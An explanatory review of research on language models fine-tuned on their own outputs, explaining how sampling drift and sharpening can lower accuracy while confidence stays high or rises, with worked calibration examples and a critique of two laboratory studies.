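# Language models retrained on their own outputs: losing accuracy without losing confidence

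## How a model can get worse without seeming less sure

Own-output retraining means training a language model further on text that it, or an earlier version of it, wrote. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. People usually use these probabilities to judge how sure the model is of an answer. Retraining changes them, but not necessarily in line with how often the answers are right. Silent degradation is a loss of accuracy that doesn't show up in the operator's signals, especially the model's confidence.

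Operators watch confidence because they can measure it without labels, which are correct answers from outside the model. They need labels to measure accuracy, and in medicine or law somebody has to pay an expert to supply them.

### The loop

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, ran a deliberately simple version of the loop. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 general-knowledge questions. They stored the answers without grading them, so wrong answers entered the training data in the same way as right ones. They then fine-tuned the model on the 3,000 question–answer pairs, which means they continued its training on that small set, and had the updated model answer the same questions again. The experiment ran for five rounds. A round is one cycle of generating text, retraining on it and releasing the new version; many papers call it a generation.

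Some developers deliberately retrain a model on its own outputs, to improve it or to save the cost of labels. They do this with code as well as question answering. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) covers code-writing models that trained on their own programs for five rounds. All of them scored lower at the end than at the start, even when a review step screened the programs first.

A model's outputs can also enter later training data by accident. Model-written text reaches the web, and developers collect web text to train the next model. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) describes the same process in medical records, where AI-written reports become training data for later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports a commercial case. The company had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar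 creatures while training one optional chat personality. The habit then appeared in answers without that personality, and when staff searched the fine-tuning data for a later model, they found many examples containing the creatures. No failing test had revealed the problem. Because the metaphors were a matter of style rather than accuracy, the case shows only that this kind of feedback can occur in a deployed product.

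### What becomes of the old data

The effect of a loop depends heavily on what the developer does with earlier data. Suppose a developer starts with 10,000 human-written examples and the model writes 10,000 more each round. Under replacement, each new version trains only on the latest 10,000 generated examples, so the human text is gone after the first round. Under mixing, each version trains on a fixed blend, say 5,000 human examples and 5,000 newly generated ones. Under accumulation, the developer keeps all the data, so after five rounds the dataset holds 60,000 examples, including the original 10,000 human ones, which now make up a sixth of the total.

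Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, analysed replacement and mixing mathematically and described pure replacement as a worst case that is unlikely in real applications. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared replacement with accumulation in language-model experiments and reported that accumulation avoids collapse. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, compared three ways of using the data across three kinds of generative task.

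Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the most alarming results rest on replacing old data with new, which is implausible because leading laboratories do not delete their data between models. That is a fair point about pretraining, the long first phase on web-scale text, which is what they set out to discuss. It carries less weight for fine-tuning, because a team that updates a deployed model using only that model's recent answers is replacing data at that stage, whatever the original training set contained.

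Separately, each round can start from the previous version's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), as Sumit and colleagues did, or from the same base model, with only the data changing. Restarting from the base model does less harm but doesn't prevent it. *SIGMA* (2026) followed restarted models for 50 rounds and found that their output narrowed mildly but steadily.

Much of this literature is about model collapse, the narrowing and eventual failure of a model that trains repeatedly on generated data. Rare content goes first, since a finite sample of text will miss some rare things, and the next version cannot learn what its training data lack. Beyond that core meaning, researchers use the term loosely. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any rise in error to error that grows without limit, so two groups could look at the same graph and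 disagree about whether it showed collapse. They do take the loss of rare content seriously. Collapse can occur together with silent degradation, but they are different things. In silent degradation, a model has already lost accuracy and its confidence signal does not reflect the loss. Zhang (2026) uses a similar term, "silent collapse", for a model whose predictions narrow internally while its accuracy and other test scores still look healthy.

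### Three ways to read confidence, and two things that are not confidence

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts methods of measuring a model's confidence into three groups: token probability, agreement among repeated answers, and confidence stated in words in the model's answers.

Token probability comes straight from the model's output. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer would penalise long answers, so researchers often take the geometric mean, as in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025):

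$$\text{confidence} = \left[\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}, q)\right]^{1/n}$$

Here $q$ is the question and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the tokens of the answer. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 give a confidence of about 0.69.

The token probability of an answer depends on the text before it as well as on the answer itself. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The ranking of the answers also changed. Anyone who compares token probability from round to round therefore has to keep the prompt identical, or they will mistake a change in wording for a change in the model.

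To measure agreement, the operator asks the model the same question several times and counts how often the most common answer comes back. If nine out of ten answers match, agreement is 90%. This score is a useful sign of accuracy only when the model's mistakes vary, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores as high as one that gives the right answer every time.

The percentage a model gives when asked how sure it is is the easiest measure of confidence for users to understand, but often the least informative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a simple prompt, whether or not they are right. Stated confidence therefore starts so high that it has almost no room to rise.

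Some measures of confidence are hybrids, and two papers can use the same name for different measures. In one hybrid, P(True), the model judges its own answer as 0 or 1, and the researcher reads the probability it gives to the 1. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "token probability" for the probability of the digits in the stated confidence, not of the answer itself, and "self-consistency" for the average stated score among the answers that agree with the majority.

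Neither fluency nor low perplexity on a model's own text is confidence in any of these senses. A model can write smooth, well-formed sentences around a fact it has wrong. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean token probability over a passage, so a perplexity of 10 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On human-written text, perplexity measures how well the model predicts what people write, but on the model's own output it mostly measures how well the model predicts its own writing. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, retrained a small model entirely on generated text and found that its perplexity on its own writing was roughly stable between rounds 5 and 10, while its perplexity on held-out human text rose sharply.

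The same researchers plot a "greedy rate" under the heading of model confidence. It is the share of answers in which every token was the model's top choice. The greedy rate is at best a rough proxy for confidence, because a top token with a probability of 40%, ahead of two others at 30%, counts as much as one with a probability of 99%.

### When confidence matches accuracy

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. To measure how far a model falls short of this, they sort its answers into groups of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

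$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

There are $n$ answers in $M$ groups. Group $m$ contains $|B_m|$ answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the fraction of them that are right, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

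In a hypothetical example, a model answers 1,000 questions with an average confidence of 85% and gets 840 right. After several rounds of retraining on its own outputs, it answers the same questions with the same average confidence but gets only 760 right. Its wrong answers have increased from 160 to 240, and the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy has grown from 1 percentage point to 9.

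Now suppose that half of the answers come with 95% confidence and half with 75%. The 80 new errors can fall in more than one place:

| | At the start | Later, new errors spread evenly | Later, new errors all among the surest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, of 500 answers at 95% | 470 | 430 | 390 |
| Right, of 500 answers at 75% | 370 | 330 | 370 |
| Mean confidence | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 76% | 76% |
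| ECE | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

The last two columns have the same mean confidence, accuracy and ECE, but the models they describe would be very different to use. Many organisations send low-confidence answers to a person for checking. With an AUROC of 0.53, that rule picks out wrong answers barely better than chance.

The difference matters for repair because adjusting a model's temperature changes its confidence but not its accuracy. Temperature is a number $T$ that divides the model's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. A value above 1 flattens the probabilities and a value below 1 sharpens them. With two options at 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 gives 75% and 25%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that accuracy does not change, since the top answer stays the same.

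If the questions in the table have two options each, a temperature of about 1.64 lowers 95% confidence to 86% and 75% to 66%, almost exactly matching the model's accuracy when the new errors are spread evenly. No single temperature corrects both groups in the last column. A temperature that lowers the first group's confidence from 95% to the true 78% also lowers the other group's from 75% to 62%, although 74% of those answers are right. Choosing the temperature this way also requires labeled data.

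Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Low entropy means high confidence. Entropy is 0.69 when two options have probabilities of 50% each, 0.56 when they have 75% and 25%, and 0.33 when they have 90% and 10%. A fall in entropy from round to round is called sharpening, and detecting it requires no labels.

ECE can mislead in before-and-after comparisons because it ignores the direction of the error and usually falls when an overconfident model becomes less sure. Sumit and colleagues began with a model whose mean confidence was 96.3% and whose accuracy was 57.3%. Almost any drop in confidence would have lowered its ECE, whether or not its confidence had become a better guide to its accuracy. They therefore calibrated the starting model, kept that correction fixed, and reported mean confidence minus accuracy after the last round. A positive result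 means that the model has become overconfident since the start.

### Three patterns

Accuracy and confidence can move in several combinations, and three of them recur in the evidence.

A model's confidence can rise while its accuracy stays about the same. This happened in the loop that Sumit and colleagues ran, where accuracy ended within a percentage point of where it began. This is not strictly silent degradation, since the total number of errors has not grown, but it harms anyone who relies on a confidence threshold. If they accept every answer above 90% without review, more answers now pass, including more wrong ones.

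A model can get worse while staying just as sure or becoming surer. This is silent degradation in the strict sense, and the 1,000-question example is a case of it. Keisha and colleagues call the resulting answers "confidently wrong". On one history question, their model first gave the right answer with a token probability of 0.999. By round 6, after training on a blend with 25% generated text, it gave a wrong answer with a probability of 0.936.

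A model can also lose accuracy and confidence together. When the same researchers trained on generated text alone, the replies to that question decayed into repetitive gibberish with token probabilities near zero. A monitor would catch that, as would anyone who read the output.

Watching only for drops in confidence will reveal a worsening model only if it also becomes less sure. Watching for rises as well does not solve the problem, because a model that has truly improved may also become surer, and confidence alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Whether confidence falls, stays level or rises depends partly on how the model is retrained and sampled, and partly on how confidence is measured. A stated percentage stuck near its maximum will look level whatever happens to accuracy, even in a round when the token probabilities of the same answers have changed.

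## Theory: what retraining on one's own answers does to confidence

Suppose an operator asks a model for the capital of Australia 100 times. It answers Canberra 60 times and Sydney 40 times, and the operator trains the next version on those 100 answers. Fine-tuning usually minimises cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p(y)$ over the stored answers, where $p(y)$ is the probability that the new model gives to answer $y$. Seddik and colleagues solved this problem for a simple model that predicts one token from the text before it. The best fit is the observed frequency of each token:

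$$\hat p(y) = \frac{\text{number of times } y \text{ appears}}{\text{number of samples}}$$

So the new version gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 40%. If the old version had answered Sydney 60 times, the new one would give Sydney 60%, because the loss doesn't depend on which answer is true. The new version learns how often the old one gave an answer, not how often that answer is right.

Riis (2026) proved a more general version in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*. A learner that minimises cross-entropy on a collection of texts recovers the next-token probabilities behind those texts, or the closest ones it can represent. With unlimited samples and a perfect fit, each version would copy the one before, so calibration would not change. An overconfident model would stay equally overconfident because no outside information enters the loop to correct it.

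Real retraining loops use limited samples, and they often alter the model's probabilities during sampling. The two affect accuracy differently. Below, confidence means the probability a model gives its top answer, unless another measure is named.

### Exact samples give no average push

An exact sample is an answer drawn with the model's own probabilities, at temperature 1 and with no token excluded. Sumit and colleagues give a short derivation of what happens when a model trains on such samples. Write $\theta$ for the model's weights. Training on one sampled answer $y$ moves the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y)$, which makes $y$ more likely. To find the average movement, weight each answer's direction by the chance of drawing that answer:

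$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y)\right]=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The two probabilities cancel, leaving the change in a sum that always equals 1, which is zero. In the Canberra example, drawing Canberra raises its raw score by 0.4 of a training step, and drawing Sydney lowers it by 0.6 of a step. Canberra is drawn more often, 60% of the time, but each draw changes the score by less, so the average change is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

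Training on exact samples therefore doesn't systematically favour the top answer, but the probability can still drift at random. Ten samples from the 60% model might include seven Canberra answers, and a model retrained to fit them closely moves to 70%. The next ten samples come from the 70% model, and nothing pulls the probability back towards 60%. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) treats retraining as a random walk, in which the sample size sets the length of each step and the estimation method sets its direction.

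The derivation also holds only for the weights that produced the samples. After the first update, the model and the stored answers no longer match exactly, and a second pass over the same answers pulls the model towards them. Sumit and colleagues' standard loop made two passes and excluded unlikely tokens. When they removed the second pass and the exclusion, the entropy of the model's own answers stayed flat.

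### Random drift ends with a single answer

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) analyses where random drift eventually leads, using a discrete Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. It assumes perfect training, so the finite sample is the only source of error. In each round, the model produces $n$ answers to a question, and the frequencies of those answers become the next version's probabilities.

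An answer with probability $p$ is missing from all $n$ samples with probability $(1-p)^n$, so an answer at 5% is missing from a batch of 20 about 36% of the time. Once an answer is missing, no later version of the model produces it again. The number of surviving answers can only fall, and eventually one remains, after which every sample is identical. This end state is called fixation. *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training* (2025) separately proves that the process reaches fixation, and that it does so in a finite number of rounds when the sample size is fixed.

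The answer that survives may not be the one that started with the largest share. Because exact sampling favors no answer on average, an answer that starts at 60% has an expected share of 60% in every later round. At fixation its share is either 0% or 100%, so it must win in 60% of runs to keep that average. Seddik and colleagues proved that, in general, each answer wins with a probability equal to its starting share. Riis points out that the process is the same as Wright–Fisher drift in population genetics, where a gene variant that confers no advantage can still take over a small population or vanish from it by chance.

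An average over many runs hides this, because the expected share stays at 60% while every individual run heads for 0% or 100%. *Context Collapse* (2026) therefore argues that researchers learn more from what happens in almost every run than from the mean. The same applies to an operator with one deployed model, who has only one run.

### A calibrated model at 60% confidence

A hypothetical example shows how random drift affects accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model answers many two-option questions, putting 60% on one option and 40% on the other, so its top answer is right on 60% of the questions. The operator retrains it on exact samples of its own answers until every question reaches fixation, with all the probability on one option. Each question drifts independently.

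On 60% of the questions the original top answer wins, and it is right 60% of the time. On the other 40% the original second choice wins, and it is right 40% of the time. The final accuracy is

$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$$

Confidence is now 100% on every question, and accuracy has fallen from 60% to 52%. This is silent degradation in the strict sense, and the procedure that caused it has no bias towards confident answers.

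The damage starts well before fixation. If the operator draws ten samples per question and refits perfectly, then after one round the original second choice leads on about 17% of the questions and ties on another 20%. Breaking ties at random gives the middle row:

| | Mean confidence in top answer | Accuracy of top answer | Accuracy of one randomly sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 60% | 52% |
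| After one round of ten samples | 65% | 55% | 52% |
| At fixation | 100% | 52% | 52% |

The last column stays at 52% because random drift doesn't change the average accuracy of a single randomly drawn answer. That accuracy is only 52% in the starting model because 40% of the draws are the weaker option. Drift does destroy the advantage of taking the top answer, since a chance run of samples can make the weaker option the most likely one, and the model keeps no record of its earlier preference. An evaluator would therefore report a loss of accuracy when scoring top answers, but not when scoring randomly sampled ones.

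Confidence rises even though no answer's expected share rises, because confidence depends on the share of whichever answer is ahead. If a model splits 60/40 between two answers to a question, it becomes more confident whether the split drifts to 70/30 or to 30/70.

For a calibrated two-option question with starting confidence $c$, accuracy eventually falls by $(2c-1)(1-c)$. The loss is zero at 50% confidence, where the model has no advantage to lose, and at 100%, where its confidence does not drift. The loss is largest when the model moderately favors one answer, peaking at 12.5 percentage points at 75% confidence.

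Adjusting the temperature cannot repair a model at fixation. A probability of zero stays zero at any temperature, and AUROC is 0.5 because all answers now have the same confidence. Recovering the original ranking would require information from outside the loop or a saved copy of an earlier version of the model.

### Sharpened sampling raises confidence and leaves the top answer alone

Now let the operator sample at a temperature of 0.8 in place of 1. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning*, write the altered probabilities directly in terms of the originals. With two options and a top answer at $p$, the formula is

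$$p'=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

At $T=0.8$, a 60% answer appears in 62.4% of the samples. To separate this effect from random drift, suppose that the operator draws so many samples that chance plays no part, and that each version fits them perfectly. The next version starts from 62.4%, and sampling sharpens it again:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 60.0% | 62.4% | 65.3% | 68.8% | 72.9% | 77.5% |
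| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

By round 10 of this invented example, confidence reaches about 98%, but accuracy stays the same because changing the temperature doesn't change which answer is most likely. The sharpening can be reversed, unlike the damage from random drift. Five rounds at temperature 0.8 multiply every raw score by $1.25^5$, or about 3.05, so dividing all the scores by that number restores the original probabilities on every question.

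Common ways to sharpen include sampling below temperature 1 and top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 95%. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes such truncation as standard practice. Without it, a model's entropy per step tends to grow as its text gets longer, and its mistakes increase too. Deployed systems therefore rarely use exact samples, so a team that stores a product's normal outputs for retraining is usually storing sharpened ones.

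Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, proved how the sampling method determines whether training raises or lowers a model's entropy. They studied reinforcement learning, where each sampled answer carries a positive or negative weight. Ordinary training on one's own answers is the special case where all the weights are equal and positive. They call a sampler sharper than the model if it favours tokens more the likelier they already are, which covers top-p, top-k (keep the $k$ likeliest tokens) and any temperature below 1. With equal positive weights, training on samples from a sharper sampler lowers the model's entropy, and training on samples drawn at a temperature above 1 raises it. Exact sampling has no effect to first order, so any average effect shrinks with the square of the training step and is very small for small steps.

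The proof assumes plain gradient steps and separate scores for each context. Most laboratories use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's update individually, and Wang and colleagues note that this rescaling can reverse the direction of the entropy change for individual contexts. But in their direct tests of a constant weight, Adam and plain steps moved entropy in the same direction.

The effect of truncation can grow or fade with repeated retraining, depending on the kind of truncation. In Wang and colleagues' simplified model of top-k sampling, the effect weakens as the excluded tokens lose probability, because there is less left to cut off. Sumit and colleagues describe the opposite tendency for top-p. As a model grows more confident, its most likely token alone passes the 95% threshold at more steps, leaving the sampler only one choice at those steps. Consensus training goes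 further than either because it replaces the whole spread of answers with the most common one.

### How many rounds it takes

Seddik and colleagues derived an exact formula for how quickly random drift concentrates a model's probabilities. Let $S_m$ be the expected sum of squared probabilities after $m$ rounds, with $n$ samples per round:

$$S_m = 1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^m(1-S_0)$$

The sum of squares is also the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, so the formula predicts the agreement an operator would measure. For the 60/40 model with ten samples per question, agreement rises from 0.52 to about 0.72 after five rounds. A randomly sampled answer is still right 52% of the time.

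The same researchers put bounds on the expected time to fixation. For the 60/40 question, it is between 10 and 44 rounds with ten samples, and between about 960 and 480,000 rounds with 1,000 samples. Their simulations suggest that the true time grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, which would put it much nearer the lower bound in the second case.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, studied how quickly a model forgets a particular word. A word that appeared $\lambda$ times in the original data survives $k$ rounds of retraining with a probability of at least $1-e^{-\lambda/k}$. After five rounds, this lower bound is 86% for a word that appeared ten times and 18% for a word that appeared once. They also found that when a bell curve is repeatedly fitted to its own samples, its spread shrinks to nothing over roughly $n$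 rounds, where $n$ is the number of samples drawn each round.

Seddik and colleagues call collapse relatively fast, whereas Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting takes a long time in these simple models. Their mathematics does not conflict. Suresh and colleagues had in mind a large corpus, with a million tokens per round in one experiment. Seddik and colleagues note that a language model meets so many different contexts that even a large corpus contains few samples of each. Fine-tuning on stored answers is an extreme case, since a loop that keeps one answer per question has $n=1$. Under the perfect-fit assumption, every question would reach fixation in a single round. Actual fine-tuning does not behave that way, mainly because it stops far short of a perfect fit.

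Drawing more samples each round slows the random walk. Xu and colleagues analysed the repeated estimation of an average and found that the variance of the final estimate is the sum of $1/n_t$ over all rounds $t$. With a constant sample size, this sum grows without limit. It stays finite if the sample size grows faster than linearly with the round number, and doubling the sample every round keeps the total within twice the variance of the first estimate. A biased estimation method needs even faster growth. Few operators could keep doubling the sample for long, because ten doublings multiply the data about a thousandfold.

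### What keeping the old data does

Accumulation achieves a similar result at a lower cost. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* includes a theorem for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. In each round the fitted model generates new target values, random noise is added, and the next model learns from them. Let $E_1$ be the test error after the first round. If each round's data replace the last, the error after $n$ rounds is $nE_1$. If all the data stay, it is

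$$E_n = E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1\approx 1.64\,E_1$$

Accumulating data dilutes the noise from each round. Round $i$ supplies $1/i$ of the dataset, so the effect of its noise on the fitted weights is scaled by $1/i$, and its contribution to the squared error by $1/i^2$. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* also considers an intermediate method that discards old data but generates a larger batch each round, matching the size the accumulated dataset would have reached. With this method, the error grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

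| Rounds | Latest data only | Latest data only, in growing batches | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | about 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 100 | about 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | unbounded | unbounded | 1.64 |

*Test error as a multiple of the first-round error.*

Comparing the last two columns shows that volume alone does not explain the benefit; the original data have to stay in the set. The bound also depends on training on all the accumulated data. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that training on a fixed-size sample of that data leads to a slow decline. A team with a fixed training budget has to train on such a sample. The theorem's bound did not carry over to every kind of model either. In the same paper, the error of an image generator kept rising under accumulation, though much more slowly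 than under replacement.

A regression model outputs a number and has no confidence in the sense used here, so the theorem bounds error but does not cover calibration. Marchi and colleagues' work is more relevant because they studied accumulating data in a model that assigns probabilities to answers. With exact sampling and unbiased fitting errors, the expected probabilities stay at their starting values. The actual probabilities drift randomly, but only a finite distance before they settle, and this distance is shorter when the original dataset is larger.

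In the 60/40 case, suppose the original data hold ten answers per question, six for one option and four for the other. Exact samples are then added one at a time, indefinitely, and the model is refitted after each. No question reaches fixation, but the weaker option ends up ahead on about 25% of them, which leaves mean confidence at 65% and accuracy at 55%. That is almost the same damage as a single round of replacement with ten samples. If the original set holds 100 answers per question in the same proportions, the weaker option overtakes on only about 2%. Accumulation therefore protects accuracy only where the original data are plentiful, which by definition excludes rare topics.

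Marchi and colleagues found that when answers are sampled at any temperature below 1, a model that fits its data well ends up producing almost nothing but a single answer. This happens even if the original data stay in the training set, because the ratio of generated to original data grows without limit. Only adding enough outside data in every round prevents it. The language-model experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* seem to contradict this result, since test error did not rise, even at a temperature of 0.3, when each round's generated data were added to the earlier data.

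The two findings concern different numbers of rounds. If the answer that starts at 60% is sampled at temperature 0.8, and every round adds a batch as large as the original data, confidence reaches about 64% after five rounds. It reaches 77.5% when each batch replaces the last. Each added batch is a smaller part of the total, so the sharpening slows but never stops. A laboratory that runs only a few rounds could easily miss the effect.

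Mixing the original data into every round works better than letting it become a shrinking share of a growing dataset. Seddik and colleagues showed that the expected concentration then levels off close to its starting value when the original dataset is large, even if generated text makes up most of the mix. They also proved that each individual probability stays close to its first-round value, but only if the amount of generated data is small. That condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

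### What the idealised models leave out

Most of these results treat each question as if it had its own adjustable probabilities, but a language model stores everything in shared weights. If training on one question also informs the model about similar ones, it partly pools their samples, which slows random drift. However, shared weights also link errors on related questions. A model that drifts towards Sydney as Australia's capital may begin to place the country's parliament there as well.

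The 52% in the worked case is an average, and how far a single run can land from it depends on how linked the errors are. If 1,000 questions drift independently, nearly every run would end within about three points of 52%. If large groups of questions drift together, a single run could lose much more than eight points, or could even gain. Stable confidence on the training questions also doesn't guarantee stable confidence elsewhere. In the loop where Sumit and colleagues kept entropy flat on the model's own answers, the model's confidence on separate multiple-choice questions still changed.

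Shumailov and colleagues list two kinds of error besides finite sampling: a model may be unable to represent the true probabilities, and training may not find the best fit. The Markov chain excludes both, but their language-model experiment included them. The experiment also generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search is a strong form of sharpening, so the experiment cannot show how much of the damage came from random drift. Shumailov and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory mostly describes an unlimited number of rounds, whereas their experiments covered a few.

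*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) tests the drift prediction directly against trained models. It calculates how many rare words should survive each round if finite sampling were the only cause of loss, with no parameters to tune. OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, lost more rare words than predicted in the first round and fewer in later rounds. Finite sampling alone therefore does not account for the course of the loss, and the size of the effect in a working system has to be measured in experiments.

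## Laboratory loops that measured both accuracy and confidence

Two research groups have repeatedly retrained a small language model on its own outputs while tracking its accuracy and some measure of its confidence. Keisha and colleagues saw accuracy fall, and they published examples of wrong answers with token probabilities above 90%. Sumit and colleagues saw accuracy hold almost steady while confidence rose. Only the first result is silent degradation in the strict sense, but Sumit and colleagues measured confidence much better. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) also saw calibration error grow over successive rounds, but their models were prompted to revise their answers, and the only fine-tuning used an outside dataset.

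### Gemma retrained on Wikipedia text

Keisha and colleagues worked with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model already trained to follow instructions. They cut WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into 8,000 pieces of 64 tokens. In each round, the latest version of the model wrote 64-token continuations of some or all of the pieces, and these replaced the originals in the training set. Generated text made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the set. Each round of training covered only half the set, so the model changed gradually enough to follow for up to 15 rounds.

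The test was a different kind of task. After each round, the model answered 500 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, 100 each on global facts, world religions, geography, US history and world history. The researchers removed the letters A to D but left the four answer options in the question, so guessing would still score about 25%.

With 25% generated text, accuracy held up until the later rounds. With 50%, it began to fall about midway. With 100%, it fell within the first few rounds, and the output then became incoherent. Keisha and colleagues divide this decline into three stages: reliable answers, then a period they call knowledge collapse, and finally a breakdown in which accuracy approaches guessing. During knowledge collapse, the model still answers in the requested form, but more of its answers are wrong. They consider this stage the most dangerous because readers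 can't detect the errors from the form of the answers.

The main example is a question about what the Spanish wanted in America, based on a passage about the conquistador Hernando Cortés. The right answer is that they wanted to expand the territories under Spanish control. The model's most common wrong answer was that they were escaping oppression at home.

| Round | 25% generated | 50% generated | 100% generated |
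|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right, 0.999 | right, 0.999 | wrong, 0.907 |
| 4 | right, 0.945 | wrong, 0.928 | incoherent, 0.078 |
| 6 | wrong, 0.936 | wrong, 0.979 | incoherent, 0.013 |
| 10 | wrong, 0.982 | wrong, 0.927 | incoherent, 0.002 |
| 12 | wrong, 0.957 | wrong, 0.928 | incoherent, 0.006 |

*Answers to the Cortés question, with their token probabilities.*

An operator who had a person check every answer with confidence below 90% would have missed all seven wrong answers in the first two columns.

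### How far the evidence for "confidently wrong" goes

The table's first row has a problem. Round 0 is the unmodified model, so all three columns should start with the same answer and probability. A model can't assign a probability of 0.999 to one answer and 0.907 to a different one for the same prompt. Either the prompts or the models differed, or the table contains a mistake.

The drop in confidence in this example looks larger when expressed as odds. A probability of 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1, and 0.936 means odds of about 15 to 1. The model's confidence was still above any threshold an operator would be likely to set, but someone who compared each answer's log-probability with its starting value would have seen a large drop.

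The evidence that confidence persists comes from single questions and from the greedy rate, which is only a rough proxy for confidence. Keisha and colleagues also computed an average log-probability for each answer option, so they could have reported ECE and AUROC over all 500 questions. They report neither, so readers can't tell whether the Cortés question is typical.

The pattern was quite different for another question in the same paper, which asked for another name for mudras, the hand gestures in Buddhist art. The unmodified model answered correctly with a token probability of 0.960. By round 2 it answered "religious clothing", with a probability of 0.509. The correct answer came back in rounds 4 to 8, while its probability fell from 0.844 to 0.660. The wrong answer then returned, with probabilities of 0.655, 0.741 and finally 0.176. A 90% threshold would have flagged every answer after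 round 0, including the correct ones. In an appendix, the researchers describe an early collapse of confidence in this run, which is hard to reconcile with their main account of a model that stays confident while it loses facts. They don't count how many questions followed each pattern.

The mudras example comes from a test of a possible remedy. One run used general Wikipedia text, and the other used passages selected for their closeness to world religions, the subject of the exam. Accuracy fell by about 0.84 percentage points per round with general text and 0.05 with selected text, or roughly 12.6 and 0.8 points over 15 rounds. The significance test has only 32 data points, which is consistent with one run of 16 measurements for each kind of text. Successive rounds of one run depend on each other, so the small p-value is weak evidence that a second pair of runs would give the same result.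 Keisha and colleagues also acknowledge that the benefit did not carry over to other subjects.

It is also unclear whether the model lost facts or only the habit of answering questions. A separate comparison on US history, with 50% generated text, varied only the prompt format. Average accuracy over ten rounds was 0.72 with a request for a short answer, 0.58 with a plain question and lettered options, and 0.41 with solved examples before the question. The training was the same each time, so missing facts cannot explain the 31-point gap. Some of the apparent knowledge loss is probably reduced skill at handling a particular format.

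Keisha and colleagues also define their percentages inconsistently. In the main text and one appendix, the percentage is the share of generated text. In another appendix, it is the share of human text, which would mean that the "100% synthetic" run contained no generated text. That run deteriorated fastest, so the second definition is probably a mistake. If it isn't, the 25% column in the table describes a model trained on 75% generated text. The 50% run is the same under both definitions.

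A more serious gap is the paper's lack of a run with 0% generated text. Fine-tuning an instruction-following model on fragments of Wikipedia could weaken its question answering even if people wrote every word. The damage grew with the share of generated text, so that text very likely contributed, but a 0% run would have shown how much of the loss came from the fine-tuning itself.

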